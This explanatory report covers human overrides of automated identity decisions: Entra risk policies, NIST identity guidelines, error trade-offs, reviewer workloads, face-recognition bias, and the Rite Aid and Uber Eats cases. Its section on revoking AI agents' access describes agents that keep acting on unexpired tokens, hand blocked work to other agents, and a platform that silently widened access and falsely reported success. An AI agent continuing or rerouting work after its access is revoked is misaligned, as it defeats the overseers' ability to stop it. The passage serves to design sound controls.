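# Human authority to override automated identity decisions, and who answers for its use

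## Automated identity decisions and the people who oversee them

In an automated identity decision, software accepts or rejects a claimed identity, or grants, limits or withdraws access, without a person deciding the case. Banks, employers and public agencies rely on such decisions when someone signs in, opens an account or asks for a restricted file. Most pass unnoticed, but some are wrong, and then it matters who may overrule the software and who answers for the result. Often that person is the chief information security officer (CISO), the executive in charge of an organisation's information security. Few authors have written about a CISO's "ethical override" as such, so most of the relevant material comes from related law, supervisory guidance, court cases and experiments on human review.

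### One sign-in, step by step

Suppose an employee flies abroad, opens a new laptop in her hotel and types the correct password. Her employer manages its accounts with Microsoft Entra, whose technical documentation describes what happens next.

The service first collects signals. It analyses hundreds of them during each sign-in, according to Microsoft's *Risk-based access policies*. The detections Microsoft lists use the internet address, device, browser and location, and some check whether the address belongs to an anonymising network or a known criminal group. One detection, "unfamiliar sign-in properties", compares the sign-in with the employee's history, so a new laptop on a foreign hotel network could well trigger it. For new users, this detection is disabled for at least five days while the algorithm learns their habits.

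The service combines the signals into a low, medium or high risk level for the sign-in. The level represents the probability that someone other than the account's owner made the request. A separate score for the whole account rises if, for example, the employee's password appears in a stolen database.

The employer decided in advance how to handle a "medium" risk score, in a policy that an administrator wrote. A typical policy requires a second proof of identity, such as an approval on a phone, when the score reaches a threshold of medium. If the administrator had set the threshold at "high" instead, the same employee with the same score would have signed in without a second proof.

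The policy can then allow the sign-in, ask for a second factor, require a fresh sign-in, or block the attempt. If the employee passes the extra check, the service closes the event without an administrator's involvement. Microsoft's *Common Conditional Access policy* explains that the same kind of policy blocks her if she never registered a second factor. A policy on the account-level score can also force a new password, cancel open sessions, or block the user until someone has dealt with the risk, which for the user amounts to having a disabled account.

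Some detections run only after the employee has signed in, and Microsoft allows up to 48 hours for their results to reach the reports. One example is "Atypical travel", which compares the places and times of two sign-ins. The employee might therefore work normally on Monday and face a forced password reset on Tuesday. If the software later classes a detection as a false positive, it dismisses the risk and records "AI confirmed sign-in safe". Both the reset and the dismissal can happen without anyone looking at the case.

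Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In an automated identity system, the risk level is a prediction, the policy turns it into a decision, and the block executes that decision. A wrongful block may come from a bad prediction, or from a bad policy applied to a reasonable prediction, and anyone trying to correct it has to know which.

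### Other decisions of the same kind

Opening an account involves a longer check. The identity proofing volume of *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for federal agencies and the companies that verify identities, divides the check into three steps. Resolution picks out one person. Validation confirms that the documents are genuine and the data accurate. Verification confirms that the applicant is the rightful owner of those documents. When the check is remote and unattended, software does all three steps. It inspects a photographed driving licence for tampering, compares the barcode with the printed text, matches the applicant's face to the portrait and tests whether a live person is in front of the camera. The barcode comparison follows a fixed rule, while face matching and the detection of forged images generally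 rely on machine learning, in which a model derives patterns from past examples.

Fraud checks run alongside the identity checks. NIST requires a search of death records, to catch people using the identities of the dead, and recommends checking whether a phone number has recently moved to a new device, how long an account has existed, and whether the postal address is a virtual PO box. These are mostly look-ups with a clear answer. Transaction analytics, which searches for unusual speeds, places or patterns of activity, relies more on statistical judgement and often on machine-learning models. Banks apply similar flags to existing accounts, and a flag can hold a payment or freeze the account.

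Within an organisation, the most common question is who should keep the access they have. Staff collect permissions as they change jobs, so many employers hold periodic access reviews in which a manager confirms or removes each one. Software can recommend removing a permission, for instance because the employee has not used it lately or because colleagues in the same post do not have it. The first test is a fixed rule, while the second may use a learned comparison of groups. The recommendation is only advice as long as the manager really decides, but it becomes an automated decision when the system applies it by default, for example after the manager misses a deadline. Departures are handled more simply, without machine learning. The personnel system records a leaving date and the accounts close on that date, so a mistyped date can lock out someone who still works there.

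An AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks with its own access to files and tools, identifies itself with a key or token, a string of characters that serves as its credential. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes "just-in-time provisioning", under which a system grants access when a task needs it and revokes it automatically when the task ends. The paper also repeats an estimate that machine identities outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1. This estimate is second-hand and counts every service account and token as well as AI agents, and the paper's glossary gives a ratio as high as 144 to 1, so the figure supports little more than the claim that there are very many machine identities.

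Two practitioners in Computer Weekly's *Navigating the AI access control minefield* suggest similar approaches to tokens. Aditya Sood of the networking company Aryaka recommends short-lived tokens for single tasks. Jacob Connell of the security firm Quorum Cyber points out that under older designs a token could work for hours or days without anyone rechecking its holder, and he wants the system to check the holder's standing each time a token is presented. Both men work for firms with something to sell in this area, though the technical point holds regardless. Expiry at the end of a task is a fixed rule, but spotting an agent that has begun to behave oddly requires anomaly detection. Microsoft now offers detections for agents in preview.

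### Fixed rules and learned scores

Most of these decisions mix the two, as the hotel sign-in did when it fed a learned score into a policy that a person had written. The mix matters to anyone who later reviews the decision.

Two of the detections in Microsoft's list require different kinds of review. For "leaked credentials", the service checks passwords found in criminal forums and breach collections against those an organisation currently uses. It raises an alert only on a confirmed match, and always rates it high. The reviewer has to establish whether the leaked password was still in use, which is a question of fact. For "unfamiliar sign-in properties", the reviewer has to judge whether an inference about one particular person holds, and the best evidence may be something that wasn't available to the model, such as the employee's conference booking.

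The reviewer may also be unable to work out how the score was calculated. D'Haese (2021), in *Entra ID High Risk Sign-in*, a detection rule for the security software company Elastic, notes that Microsoft does not give specific details of how it calculates risk. The service shows some of the reasons for flagging an unfamiliar sign-in, but far too little for a customer to recompute the risk level. Vendors also retune their models. Microsoft reports that it has reduced the noise in its "anomalous token" detection, which looks for signs that someone has stolen a session, but says that its low and medium alerts are still more likely than normal to be false. A "medium" rating presumably means something slightly different after such a change, even though the customer's policy is the same.

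Fixed rules also go wrong. Microsoft warns that a user who is subject to two conflicting risk policies may have to satisfy both or may be blocked. An administrator can see that fault in the configuration and fix it for everyone at once, but an error made by a machine learning model may affect a single person and leave no faulty line to fix. NIST sets separate requirements for identity providers that use machine learning. ATARC (2026), an implementation guide from an identity management working group, lists these under "Key Operational Requirements" with redress, the process for resolving applicants' complaints.

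### False rejection and false acceptance

An automated identity decision is a false rejection if it blocks a legitimate person or session, and a false acceptance if it lets an impostor or a hostile session through. Any system that scores people and applies a threshold will produce both errors, unless the scores of honest and hostile users never overlap.

Suppose a system gives each sign-in a risk score from 0 to 100 and blocks any that score at or above a threshold. In one week it handles 10,000 legitimate sign-ins and 20 hostile ones. These numbers are invented, but legitimate sign-ins generally far outnumber hostile ones.

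| Block at a score of | Legitimate sign-ins blocked (false rejections) | Hostile sign-ins let through (false acceptances) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 or more | 900 | 1 |
| 60 or more | 200 | 5 |
| 80 or more | 50 | 12 |

Moving the threshold from 40 to 80 lets through 850 more legitimate sign-ins and 11 more hostile ones. No threshold can separate the two groups completely, because some honest travellers look more suspicious than some careful thieves. Telling them apart takes better information, so many policies ask for further proof when the score is in the middle of the scale instead of blocking the sign-in outright. Some legitimate users will fail this extra step or give up, though.

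For one-to-one face comparison, NIST allows at most one false match in 10,000 (a false acceptance) and one false non-match in 100 (a false rejection). The permitted rate of false rejection is therefore a hundred times that of false acceptance. For automated document checks, the limit is 10% for each kind of error, so a compliant system may reject one genuine document in ten. If a provider's false rejection rates were exactly at the limits for both checks, and failures on the two were independent, about 109 of every 1,000 honest applicants would fail at least one. A good provider should do better, but the errors these limits allow show why NIST also requires a route for complaints.

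NIST requires one fixed threshold for everyone but allows performance for any demographic group to be up to 25% worse than for the whole population. If the overall false non-match rate is 0.6%, a group's rate may therefore reach 0.75%. The guidelines are stricter about searches that compare one face with a whole database to find duplicate accounts. A provider may not refuse enrolment because of such a match until a person has reviewed it. The guidelines give twins as an example of people who could be mistaken for each other.

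A false rejection first harms the person rejected, who cannot work, reach her money or claim a benefit. The organisation loses her labour or custom, but usually later and less. A false acceptance harms the organisation and the owner of the account or identity that the impostor used, who may be the last to learn of it. The severity of each error depends on the case. The base volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) requires organisations to consider legitimate users who cannot get in, or who give up in frustration, when choosing their controls. The measures NIST suggests tracking include failure rates, fraud rates, help-desk feedback and the time taken to answer complaints. Fraud rates alone would not show how often legitimate users are rejected.

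### The people

The CISO sets security policy, runs or supervises the controls and advises senior management on the remaining risks. Day to day, an identity team configures the sign-in service, writes policies like the one in the hotel example and handles lockouts. Fraud staff investigate suspicious accounts and payments. Compliance staff check that the organisation follows the law and its own rules, which may require it to refuse a customer everyone else wants to admit. Each system also has a business owner, such as the head of retail banking for a banking app, who wants customers to get through and whose budget suffers when they do not. The board of directors, which would rarely see an individual sign-in, decides how much risk the organisation will bear overall and holds the executives to it.

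Identity providers also have what NIST calls trusted referees. They are trained to make risk-based decisions about individual applicants who cannot pass the normal process, perhaps because they recently changed their name.

None of these people is clearly qualified to set the threshold alone. NIST recommends bringing together experts on privacy, customer experience and fraud, and requires organisations to follow a documented governance approach and to justify in writing any departure from the assurance level they first assessed. It leaves each organisation to decide how to balance the risks. In US federal agencies, an "authorizing official" accepts the risk of running a system, and NIST advises these officials to ask outside identity providers for evidence that they followed NIST's risk process.

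Many firms, especially banks, arrange these roles in three lines. The first line is the operating units, which take risks in the course of business and run the controls over those risks. It includes the business owner, usually the identity team and often the fraud desk. The second line is the risk and compliance functions, which set limits, monitor the first line and challenge its choices. The third line is internal audit, which examines the other two and reports to the board, normally through an audit committee. A CISO who runs the sign-in service belongs to the first line, and one who writes the standards and checks on others belongs to the second, but many CISOs do both. When a CISO who does both overrules the software, she may be correcting a control that her own team built, under a policy that she wrote.

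## What an override is and the forms it takes

An override is a human act that replaces, reverses or suspends the result of an automated decision. Someone who unblocks the employee in her hotel reverses the result. Someone who lets her in for one day while the identity team investigates suspends it, and someone who accepts a video call with her manager in place of the second factor she cannot supply replaces it. These acts are overrides whether or not the person who takes them is right, senior or well informed.

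### Acts that resemble an override

Under prior approval, the software's decision takes effect only once a person agrees to it, whereas a decision subject to override takes effect even if the person does nothing. Design frameworks often fail to distinguish the two. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (Kang, Yang and Amin, 2025), for example, calls for critical decisions to be "supervised, validated, or overridable" by authorised people. Read literally, that criterion is met even if a person only watches, which does nothing for an employee whom the software has wrongly locked out.

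An appeal is a request from the affected person. It may lead to an override, but the clerk who receives it may have no power to change the decision. Many overrides begin without an appeal, for instance when an analyst notices a bad batch of alerts.

A standing exception is a decision made in advance. If a company exempts its night-shift operators from a rule about unusual hours, the software applies the exemption when one of them signs in at 3 a.m., and nobody overrides anything. Granting the exemption because the rule has just locked out an operator is a small override, since the person granting it rejects the rule's result.

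Routine tuning is the hardest to distinguish from an override, because the configuration change can be identical. An identity team that raises a threshold from medium to high after a quarterly review of error rates is maintaining the system. A CISO who orders the same change on the morning of a product launch, to avoid locking out 300 engineers, is overruling decisions the software would otherwise make. The configuration log looks the same in both cases. Only the reason for the change and the process that led to it differ, so a policy override can pass for maintenance unless someone records the reason.

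Emergency access bypasses a decision without reversing it. For example, a doctor can open an unconscious patient's record through a break-glass login, which is set up in advance for emergencies, while the original refusal remains in the system.

### Two hard cases

An administrator who receives several hundred recommendations a week to remove people's access, and approves them all as fast as she can click, overrides nothing, because the outcome is always the one the software proposed. She gives prior approval on paper, but nobody is deciding these cases in any useful sense, so the removals are still automated identity decisions. She could have refused, so every wrong removal is also a withheld override. Her record of total agreement doesn't prove that she isn't deciding, because a careful reviewer of very good software might also agree every time. The time she spends on each case and the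 evidence she opens are better indicators. Whether the law accepts her clicks as human review is a separate question.

The second case is a help desk that resets a blocked login without seeing why the software blocked it. If the reset lifts the block, it is an override, because a person has reversed the result, even though the help desk did not judge the software's decision. If the definition required such a judgment, an organisation that adopted it would not count the overrides that are most likely to admit an impostor.

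Entra's permissions allow such blind resets. Microsoft requires the Security Operator role for access to the risk reports, but an administrator with only the User Administrator role can still generate a temporary password from the user's ordinary profile page. The service then changes the user's state from "At risk" to "Remediated". The new password stops a thief who has only the old one, but not a thief who is on the phone with the administrator.

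### Direction and reach

Overrides differ in direction and reach. Changing a block to an allow either corrects a false rejection or creates a false acceptance, while changing an allow to a block either corrects a false acceptance or creates a false rejection. An override can apply to one case, to a batch of cases and the policy behind them, or to the whole system. The table sorts Microsoft Entra's functions by direction and reach. No single function performs the overrides in the bottom row, so an administrator would have to build them from the functions in the rows above.

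| Reach | Block to allow | Allow to block |
|---|---|---|
| One case | Dismiss a user's risk | Confirm a user as compromised |
| A class of cases | Dismiss all risky users with a script | Confirm as compromised every user caught in the same breach |
| Policy | Exclude users from a policy, or disable it | Lower the risk that a policy tolerates, or block a location |
| Whole system | Disable every risk policy | Block all sign-ins |

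An administrator with at least the Security Operator role can dismiss a user's risk from a report. The user's risk state then changes to "Dismissed", with the detail "Admin dismissed all risk for user". According to Microsoft's *Dismiss user risk known issues*, the risk policy stops applying to the user within minutes, though the screen may take longer to update, and the user's risk history includes the name of the administrator who dismissed the risk. Because dismissal doesn't change the password, Microsoft warns that it does not return the account to a safe state and that the administrator may still need to advise the user to change their password.

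For a single sign-in, an administrator can also choose "confirm safe". Microsoft's *How To* guide to risk feedback reserves this command for false positives, and similar sign-ins should not count as risky afterwards. The guide recommends dismissing the risk when the alert was correct but the activity was harmless, as in a penetration test (an attack the company has commissioned against itself). The service then goes on scoring similar sign-ins as before. An administrator who only wants to get one colleague back to work can therefore change later decisions by picking the wrong command. The reverse mistake is also easy to make, because Microsoft's instructions for unblocking users tell administrators to dismiss the risk once they have confirmed that the account is not in danger. That would include false positives, and an administrator who follows the instructions in those cases will not correct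 the model.

In the other direction, confirming a sign-in as compromised immediately raises the user's risk to high, according to Microsoft, but this may not remove the intruder. If no risk policy has taken effect, the administrator has to follow up by requesting a password reset, blocking the user, disabling compromised devices or revoking tokens. An access token opens a service for a limited time, and a refresh token obtains new access tokens when the old ones expire. Revoking only the refresh token can therefore leave an intruder with access until the current access token expires. Under continuous access evaluation, where services keep checking whether a token is still valid, the administrator can revoke access tokens as well.

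Policy overrides require different roles, at minimum Security Administrator for risk-based policies and Conditional Access Administrator for access policies more broadly. Microsoft advises disabling a policy that causes trouble for everyone. If it causes trouble only for particular users, Microsoft advises excluding them after checking that it is safe to admit them without the policy. Dismissing user risk requires only the lower Security Operator role, and Microsoft's list of roles sets no higher minimum for running the script that dismisses every risky user in a directory. A company that wants a senior person to approve mass dismissals would have to add that rule itself.

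None of these roles is called "CISO". A security leader may hold no administrative role and act by instructing someone who does. Her authority comes from the company's rules, but only someone whose platform settings permit the action can carry it out. An analyst may therefore have permissions that exceed her authority, and a CISO with full authority may be unable to act at night because nobody with the right role is available.

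Some decisions are also beyond the customer's direct control. Entra automatically blocks a sign-in when it detects with very high confidence that the attempt is hostile, most often because the attempt uses an outdated sign-in protocol or looks malicious. Microsoft offers no way to dismiss these blocks, but the administrator can add a known company address to the list of trusted locations, or the user can switch to a modern protocol.

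Microsoft says that the service clears a low user risk after six months if the risk has not risen, but that a medium or high risk remains until a risk policy or an administrator deals with it. A mistaken "medium" rating can therefore stay on someone's account indefinitely without anyone deciding to leave it there.

### Redress and trusted referees

NIST's guidelines deal with the same problem through complaints from people the software has refused. The redress section of the base volume requires identity providers, and the organisations that rely on them, to run a complaints process that anyone can find on a public website, use and track. They must have a dedicated function to review the evidence impartially, ask for more where necessary and settle the complaint "expeditiously", though NIST sets no deadline. They must also define who is responsible for what, train support staff in the alternatives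 open to rejected applicants, and use what they learn from complaints in their regular evaluation of the system.

One requirement mentions overriding directly. Organisations must have human support staff available to "intervene and override issue adjudication outputs generated by algorithmic support mechanisms". This covers the output of software that handles complaints, and is not a general right to have a person overrule an identity decision. If an automated support tool closes a rejected applicant's case, a person must be available to reopen it. That person can deal with the original rejection only because the complaint is about it.

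NIST also expects attackers to exploit the redress process, so organisations must test its integrity and add controls against identity fraud committed through it. With the blind password reset, for example, someone who convincingly pretends to be locked out can get past a control that he could not have beaten technically.

Trusted referees are the better-developed part of the scheme. NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* describes the people referees serve, including victims of identity theft, people without a home or a bank account, and people displaced by disasters. NIST recommends but does not require that providers offer referees, and it sets binding rules for those that do. These providers must document which failures a referee may handle. NIST suggests including failed face matches and failed look-ups, such as when an applicant does not appear in a records database. If an applicant's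 details only partly match the official record, the referee must examine evidence that explains the difference, such as proof of a recent move.

A provider that sends failed fraud checks to referees must give them a summary of what failed, which is information the help desk in the hard case did not have. Referees' training must cover forged documents, face comparison, and signs that someone is manipulating or coercing the applicant, and the provider must retest them every year on documents and faces. Providers also need controls against staff collusion, because a referee could be bribed.

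A referee who accepts an applicant after the software has refused her is making a case override, from block to allow. If the applicant asked for a referee from the start and the software never reached a result, the referee is making an ordinary human decision. NIST's record-keeping rule covers both. The provider must record why it used a referee, who the referee was, what evidence the applicant presented, which steps the referee completed and what the referee decided. It must record the referee's rationale only if the decision was negative. This protects applicants, who need a reason they can contest, but it leaves the written explanation optional for an acceptance, which could let an impostor in. A security leader who adopts these rules might reasonably ask for a sentence of explanation for acceptances as well as refusals.

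### Five modes of human authority

A person's power over a decision also depends on when she can act. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) distinguish five authority modes in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*. They wrote about robots and tested their design in simulation, so the last column of this table is inferred from the nature of identity decisions, not taken from their findings.

| Mode | What the person can do | Identity decisions it suits |
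|---|---|---|
| Approval-required | Confirm every action before it happens | Rare and drastic steps, such as deleting accounts in bulk |
| Approval-on-escalation | Confirm only high-risk actions | Identity proofing, freezing a long-standing customer's account |
| Interrupt-enabled | Pause or stop an action at any time | Long sessions, software agents, a mass withdrawal of access |
| Takeover-enabled | Assume direct control | Cases for a trusted referee, an attack in progress |
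| Review-only | Inspect the action afterwards | Routine sign-ins |

Two of the five are forms of prior approval. Interrupting and taking over count as overrides when they change a result. Review afterwards is an override only if the reviewer can undo the decision. Even a successful review may come a day late for the employee in the hotel.

Approval-on-escalation probably suits the widest range of serious identity decisions. Someone opening a bank account can usually wait a day for a human to review the decision if the alternative is a wrongful refusal, though nobody will wait ten minutes for a human to approve each sign-in. Interruption is useful for longer jobs, such as a clean-up that is withdrawing access from 5,000 people and has targeted the wrong ones. It makes no sense for a decision that takes a fraction of a second, because nobody could step in before it finished.

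In the modes that rely on alerts, the person can act only on what the monitoring catches. In the simulation by Qin and colleagues, the monitoring layer detected 61.3% of the violations that occurred while an action was under way. That figure does not show how well real detectors perform, because the researchers set the detectors' average sensitivity at 60%. But with monitoring of that quality, a supervisor with full power to interrupt would receive no alert for nearly two in five violations.

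### How many people it would take

Scale limits human authority more than any of these distinctions do. Suppose a large company's systems make 200,000 identity decisions a day and flag 1% of them, blocking each until a person has looked at it. At six minutes each, those 2,000 cases take 200 hours, the full working day of 25 reviewers on eight-hour shifts.

The company would actually need more than 25 reviewers. If each manages six productive hours a day, it would need 34, plus more to cover weekends. Cutting the time to one minute per case would reduce the 25 to about four, but a minute is hardly enough to open the evidence, and the reviewers would start to become like the administrator who approves everything.

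Even 25 diligent reviewers would never see the other 198,000 decisions, which include every hostile sign-in the software classified as legitimate. Checking all 200,000 at six minutes each would take 2,500 people. A CISO who spent an hour a day on individual cases would get through ten.

At this scale, a leader who wants to correct errors has to use samples and policy overrides. Say her team reviews a random 200 of the day's 2,000 flagged cases, which takes 20 hours, and finds that 30 were legitimate users. Then about 15% of the blocks are wrong, or 300 a day, though allowing for sampling error the true figure is probably between 200 and 400. Suppose 24 of the 30 came from a single detection that misclassifies one hotel chain's network. Correcting the roughly 240 such cases one by one would take 24 hours of review a day. A policy override that stops the detection from blocking sign-ins on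 that network would release them all at once, along with any thief using the same network. She might require a second factor there instead of letting every sign-in through.

Sampling works much less well on decisions that let people in. If 20 of the 198,000 unflagged sign-ins are hostile, a random daily sample of 200 would include one about once every fifty days. Fraud reports, customer complaints and investigations of known breaches are better sources. A leader who relies only on samples of blocked cases will learn a lot about false rejections and very little about false acceptances, so her policy overrides may lean towards leniency.

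### Revoking a software agent's access

Delays in carrying out an override are a bigger problem with software agents, because an agent can do a great deal between the decision to stop it and the moment it stops. The rules for human identities apply only partly to agents. Ryan Galluzzo, who co-wrote NIST's guidelines, said in GovCIO Media's *NIST Releases Overhauled Digital Identity Guidelines to Combat Modern Threats* that agents acting on people's behalf will require a new set of controls.

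Revoking an agent's credentials is an override from allow to block. It stops any request for which the receiving service checks whether the credential has been revoked. If a service checks only that a token has not expired, the agent can keep using it until it does. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, cites an analysis by Parakhin in which the number of unauthorised operations rises with the agent's speed multiplied by the token's lifetime. An agent that makes ten requests a second on a token with five minutes left can make 3,000 more after the security leader has revoked its credentials. If the token is instead limited to, say, 50 uses, the agent can make at most 50 more requests, however fast it works. Tallam also cites a protocol that sends a revocation to the services within one second, which would limit the same agent to about ten more requests.

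Agents also hand work to other agents. In an example of Tallam's, an analyst asks for a summary of a company's liabilities, a coordinating agent divides up the task, a retrieval agent fetches the documents and a synthesis agent writes the summary. Suppose the security leader revokes the retrieval agent's access after it has fetched a legal annex. What happens next depends on when the system checks permissions:

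- If it checks only when the task starts, the revocation changes nothing and the retrieval agent goes on fetching documents.
- If it checks at each retrieval, the agent gets no further documents, but the synthesis agent already has the annex and can use it.
- If it checks again before delivering the result, it can withhold the summary from the analyst, although the agents have by then read everything.

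The coordinating agent may meanwhile hand the rest of the retrieval to another agent with valid credentials. Jobs that the revoked agent has already submitted elsewhere, such as a scheduled transfer or a queued e-mail, can also go ahead, because the services that received them may not check again. To stop the whole activity, the leader needs a record of who delegated what to whom. Tallam asks for such a record so that an organisation can trace every result derived from an access it later finds to be unauthorised. Most of the mechanisms that Tallam surveys are only proposals or prototypes, and none meets all of the paper's requirements.

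### Stopping a system safely

Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause new problems. If the agent is moving employees to a new directory by closing each old account and then opening a new one, a stop between the two steps leaves an employee with no account. Qin and colleagues therefore distinguish pausing, which preserves the state of the work, from stopping outright and from rolling back to an earlier safe state. A security leader needs to know in advance which of these her platform can do, because an agent that has been deleting accounts may have left no earlier state to restore.

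The system's behavior when a control fails matters as much. Tallam, who works for the AI company Kamiwaza, reports a fault in a production platform that was meant to confine each user's session to one workspace. When the link to the workspace failed, the software silently fell back to a general login with wider access. Engineers fixed this by making the request fail whenever the link failed. In a second fault, the platform reported success although the same kind of link had not been made. This is one vendor's account of its own field, with no figures for how often such faults occur, but neither fault needed an attacker and both could plausibly occur elsewhere. An untested fallback may grant more access than the system it replaces, and a message confirming that an agent's access has ended is weak evidence until someone checks that the old credential no longer works.

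The largest override is shutting down the whole sign-in service, which still leaves 200,000 decisions a day to make. Letting everyone in would admit thieves, keeping everyone out would stop the business, and checking everyone manually would take the 2,500 reviewers calculated earlier. The workable fallback is nearly always simpler automation, such as a fixed rule that asks everyone for a second factor and suspends the riskiest services until the main system returns.

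Switching off the main system also needs a rehearsal. Employees who never registered a second factor will be locked out. They will all call the help desk at once, and its staff will be under pressure to reset logins without asking why. The administrators who have to switch the main system back on may be locked out too, unless someone has prepared an emergency account for them and recently checked that it works.

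## Ethical grounds and risk grounds for overruling a decision

A security leader who can overrule a decision still needs a reason to do so. She has a risk ground if the decision raises the organisation's expected loss, which is the cost of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. She has an ethical ground if the decision wrongs someone, even if it lowers that loss. Both grounds apply in the case of the employee locked out in her hotel, because her employer loses a day's work and she has done nothing to deserve the block.

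When both grounds support overruling a decision, a leader may not know which one led her to do it. She can ask whether she would still overrule the software if its mistake did the organisation no harm and nobody outside ever heard of it. If she would, she has an ethical ground. This matters because the organisation hired her to limit its losses, and few would object if she overruled software that increased them, but an ethical override may spend the organisation's money or reduce its safety for somebody else's benefit.

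### Testing the distinction

Suppose a doctor signs in at 3 a.m. from a borrowed ward computer to check an unconscious patient's allergies, and the software blocks her because the device and the hour are unusual. If the patient dies, the hospital has wronged him and may also face a large claim. The ethical and risk grounds therefore both favour letting her in, and the hospital should have emergency access ready for such cases. The risk ground weakens only if the hospital can expect no claim, perhaps because the patient has no relatives to bring one, and even then the ethical ground is as strong as before.

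Suppose an engineer copies 40 files showing that her employer faked safety tests, and plans to send them to a regulator. The bulk copying raises her insider-risk score, which estimates how likely an employee is to steal data or do other damage, and the software withdraws her access. The score reflects a real risk to the company, since she is taking files out of it and the disclosure may cost it millions. On a narrow view of risk, the block should stand, but it also silences someone trying to expose a danger to the public.

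Many countries protect some disclosures of this kind by law, so the company may face penalties for punishing the engineer, which would give it a risk ground for restoring her access. Unlike the ethical ground, this risk ground depends on the company's chance of getting caught. In practice, the CISO cannot use the logs to distinguish the engineer from a thief, because a thief who copied the same 40 files would leave the same logs.

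Ethical grounds can also favour a block. A man signs in to his wife's bank account with a password he remembers, from a laptop they used to share, to see where she has been spending money since she left him. The software recognises the device and rates the session as low risk. The bank stands to lose almost nothing, but the wife may be in danger.

### When a face check fails one group more often

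Suppose a company checks the faces of 100,000 legitimate users. The software falsely rejects 1% of a group of 90,000, or 900 people. It falsely rejects 4% of the other 10,000, or 400 people. The smaller group, a tenth of the users, therefore receives 31% of the false rejections.

The company may have only a weak risk ground for acting, because the overall rejection rate is 1.3% and a better algorithm could cost more than the lost business is worth. The ethical objection is that members of the smaller group are four times as likely to lose access through no fault of their own. The system would also breach both NIST limits described earlier, since the overall rate exceeds 1% and the smaller group's rate is far more than 25% higher than that rate.

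The table shows what different responses would do, with invented effects.

| Response | Rejections left among the 90,000 | Rejections left among the 10,000 | Smaller group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 400 | 31% |
| Staff restore half of those rejected in each group | 450 | 200 | 31% |
| Staff restore 60% in the larger group and 40% in the smaller, whose members complain less often | 360 | 240 | 40% |
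| A more lenient threshold halves both rejection rates | 450 | 200 | 31% |
| A better algorithm brings both rates to 1% | 900 | 100 | 10% |

Case overrides help the people who get them, but the software keeps rejecting 4% of the smaller group at the next check. Even if staff restored everyone, members of that group would still have to ask four times as often. If they are also less likely to complain, case overrides make the disparity worse.

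A policy override can remove the disparity, but only if it addresses the cause. The more lenient threshold leaves the ratio between the groups' error rates unchanged and lets in more impostors. A special threshold for the smaller group would weaken protection for its members' accounts, and NIST requires one threshold for everyone. Until a better algorithm is available, the leader could let anyone who fails the face check use another strong proof, such as a security key. The error rates would stay unequal, but most people who were rejected would face a minute's delay instead of losing their account.

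### What NIST has measured

Real differences between groups can be larger than in this example, at least for false matches, in which the software takes two people for one. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a presentation by a NIST scientist, gives results for one algorithm on men aged 20 to 35, using the same threshold worldwide. The algorithm falsely matched two men from Eastern Europe in about 1 of 24,000 comparisons and two men from West Africa in about 1 of 1,550, a rate more than 15 times as high. These figures do not show how often an arbitrary impostor would get in, because men of similar age and origin are harder to tell apart than random strangers.

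NIST found in 2019 that most face recognition algorithms performed differently across demographic groups. The size of the gap depends on the algorithm. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a running comparison whose tables date from March 2025, lists the best and worst group for each one.

False rejections and false matches also have different causes. According to NIST, false rejections depend heavily on the quality of the photograph. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a fixed camera can catch very tall or very short people at a bad angle. A leader might reduce these errors by changing the lighting or the on-screen instructions. False matches occur even with excellent photographs, when an algorithm gives strangers in one group higher similarity scores than strangers in another. This can happen if the algorithm's training images included too few people from the first group. A different algorithm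 may fix the problem, but better lighting will not. Grother also warns against keeping old algorithms in service, because newer ones make far fewer errors.

At sign-in, a false match can let an impostor in. When the software searches a list of suspects, a false match makes an innocent person a suspect.

### Rite Aid

The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of its stores from 2012 to 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sued the company over this in December 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rite Aid Banned From AI Facial Recognition by FTC After Misuse* (2023). Rite Aid settled, so what follows are the FTC's allegations, not a court's findings.

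Rite Aid built a watchlist of tens of thousands of images, many of them blurred stills from security cameras or photographs from employees' phones. Grother shows that a very low-resolution image can get a high match score for the wrong person. When the software found a match, it sent an alert to employees' phones. According to the FTC, most entries carried the instruction "Approach and Identify", which meant employees should ask the customer to leave and call the police if the customer refused. Staff followed customers, searched them and accused them in front of their families.

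An employee could therefore, in principle, have chosen not to act on an alert. But according to the FTC, Rite Aid's training barely mentioned false matches, and the company told staff to act on the alerts. A later version of the system let employees report a "bad match". Rite Aid required them to do so but never made sure that they did, and it did not track how often the software was wrong.

In one five-day period, a single image on the watchlist produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle. Correcting those alerts one at a time would have required shop staff to make more than 900 judgments. Deleting the image would have stopped them all, but someone with the authority to delete it also had to be counting the alerts.

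The FTC alleged that Rite Aid's facial recognition system was more likely to produce false matches in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly white ones. Rite Aid also used the system disproportionately in stores in mainly non-white neighbourhoods, according to *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium*, an article by the US privacy group EPIC. People there were subject to more of the system's searches, and each search was more likely to be wrong. Equalising the error rates would have removed only part of that inequality.

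Under the proposed settlement, Rite Aid could not use face recognition for security or surveillance for five years. After that, it would have to shut down any automated biometric security system if it had reason to believe that the system's errors contributed to a risk of harm to consumers, even if the system saved the company money. The clause in effect turns an ethical ground for overriding a whole system into a legal duty. When the FTC announced the order, two courts still had to approve it.

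### Manjang and Uber Eats

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a black courier in Oxfordshire, started working for Uber Eats in November 2019. The app did not regularly ask for selfies then, but later asked more often, according to BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*. Late on 30 April 2021, Uber told him it had permanently suspended him for sharing his account, and then said he had failed a face check. He denied sharing the account, called the algorithm racist and asked for a person to look at his photographs. Uber confirmed its decision the next morning, citing "continued mismatches".

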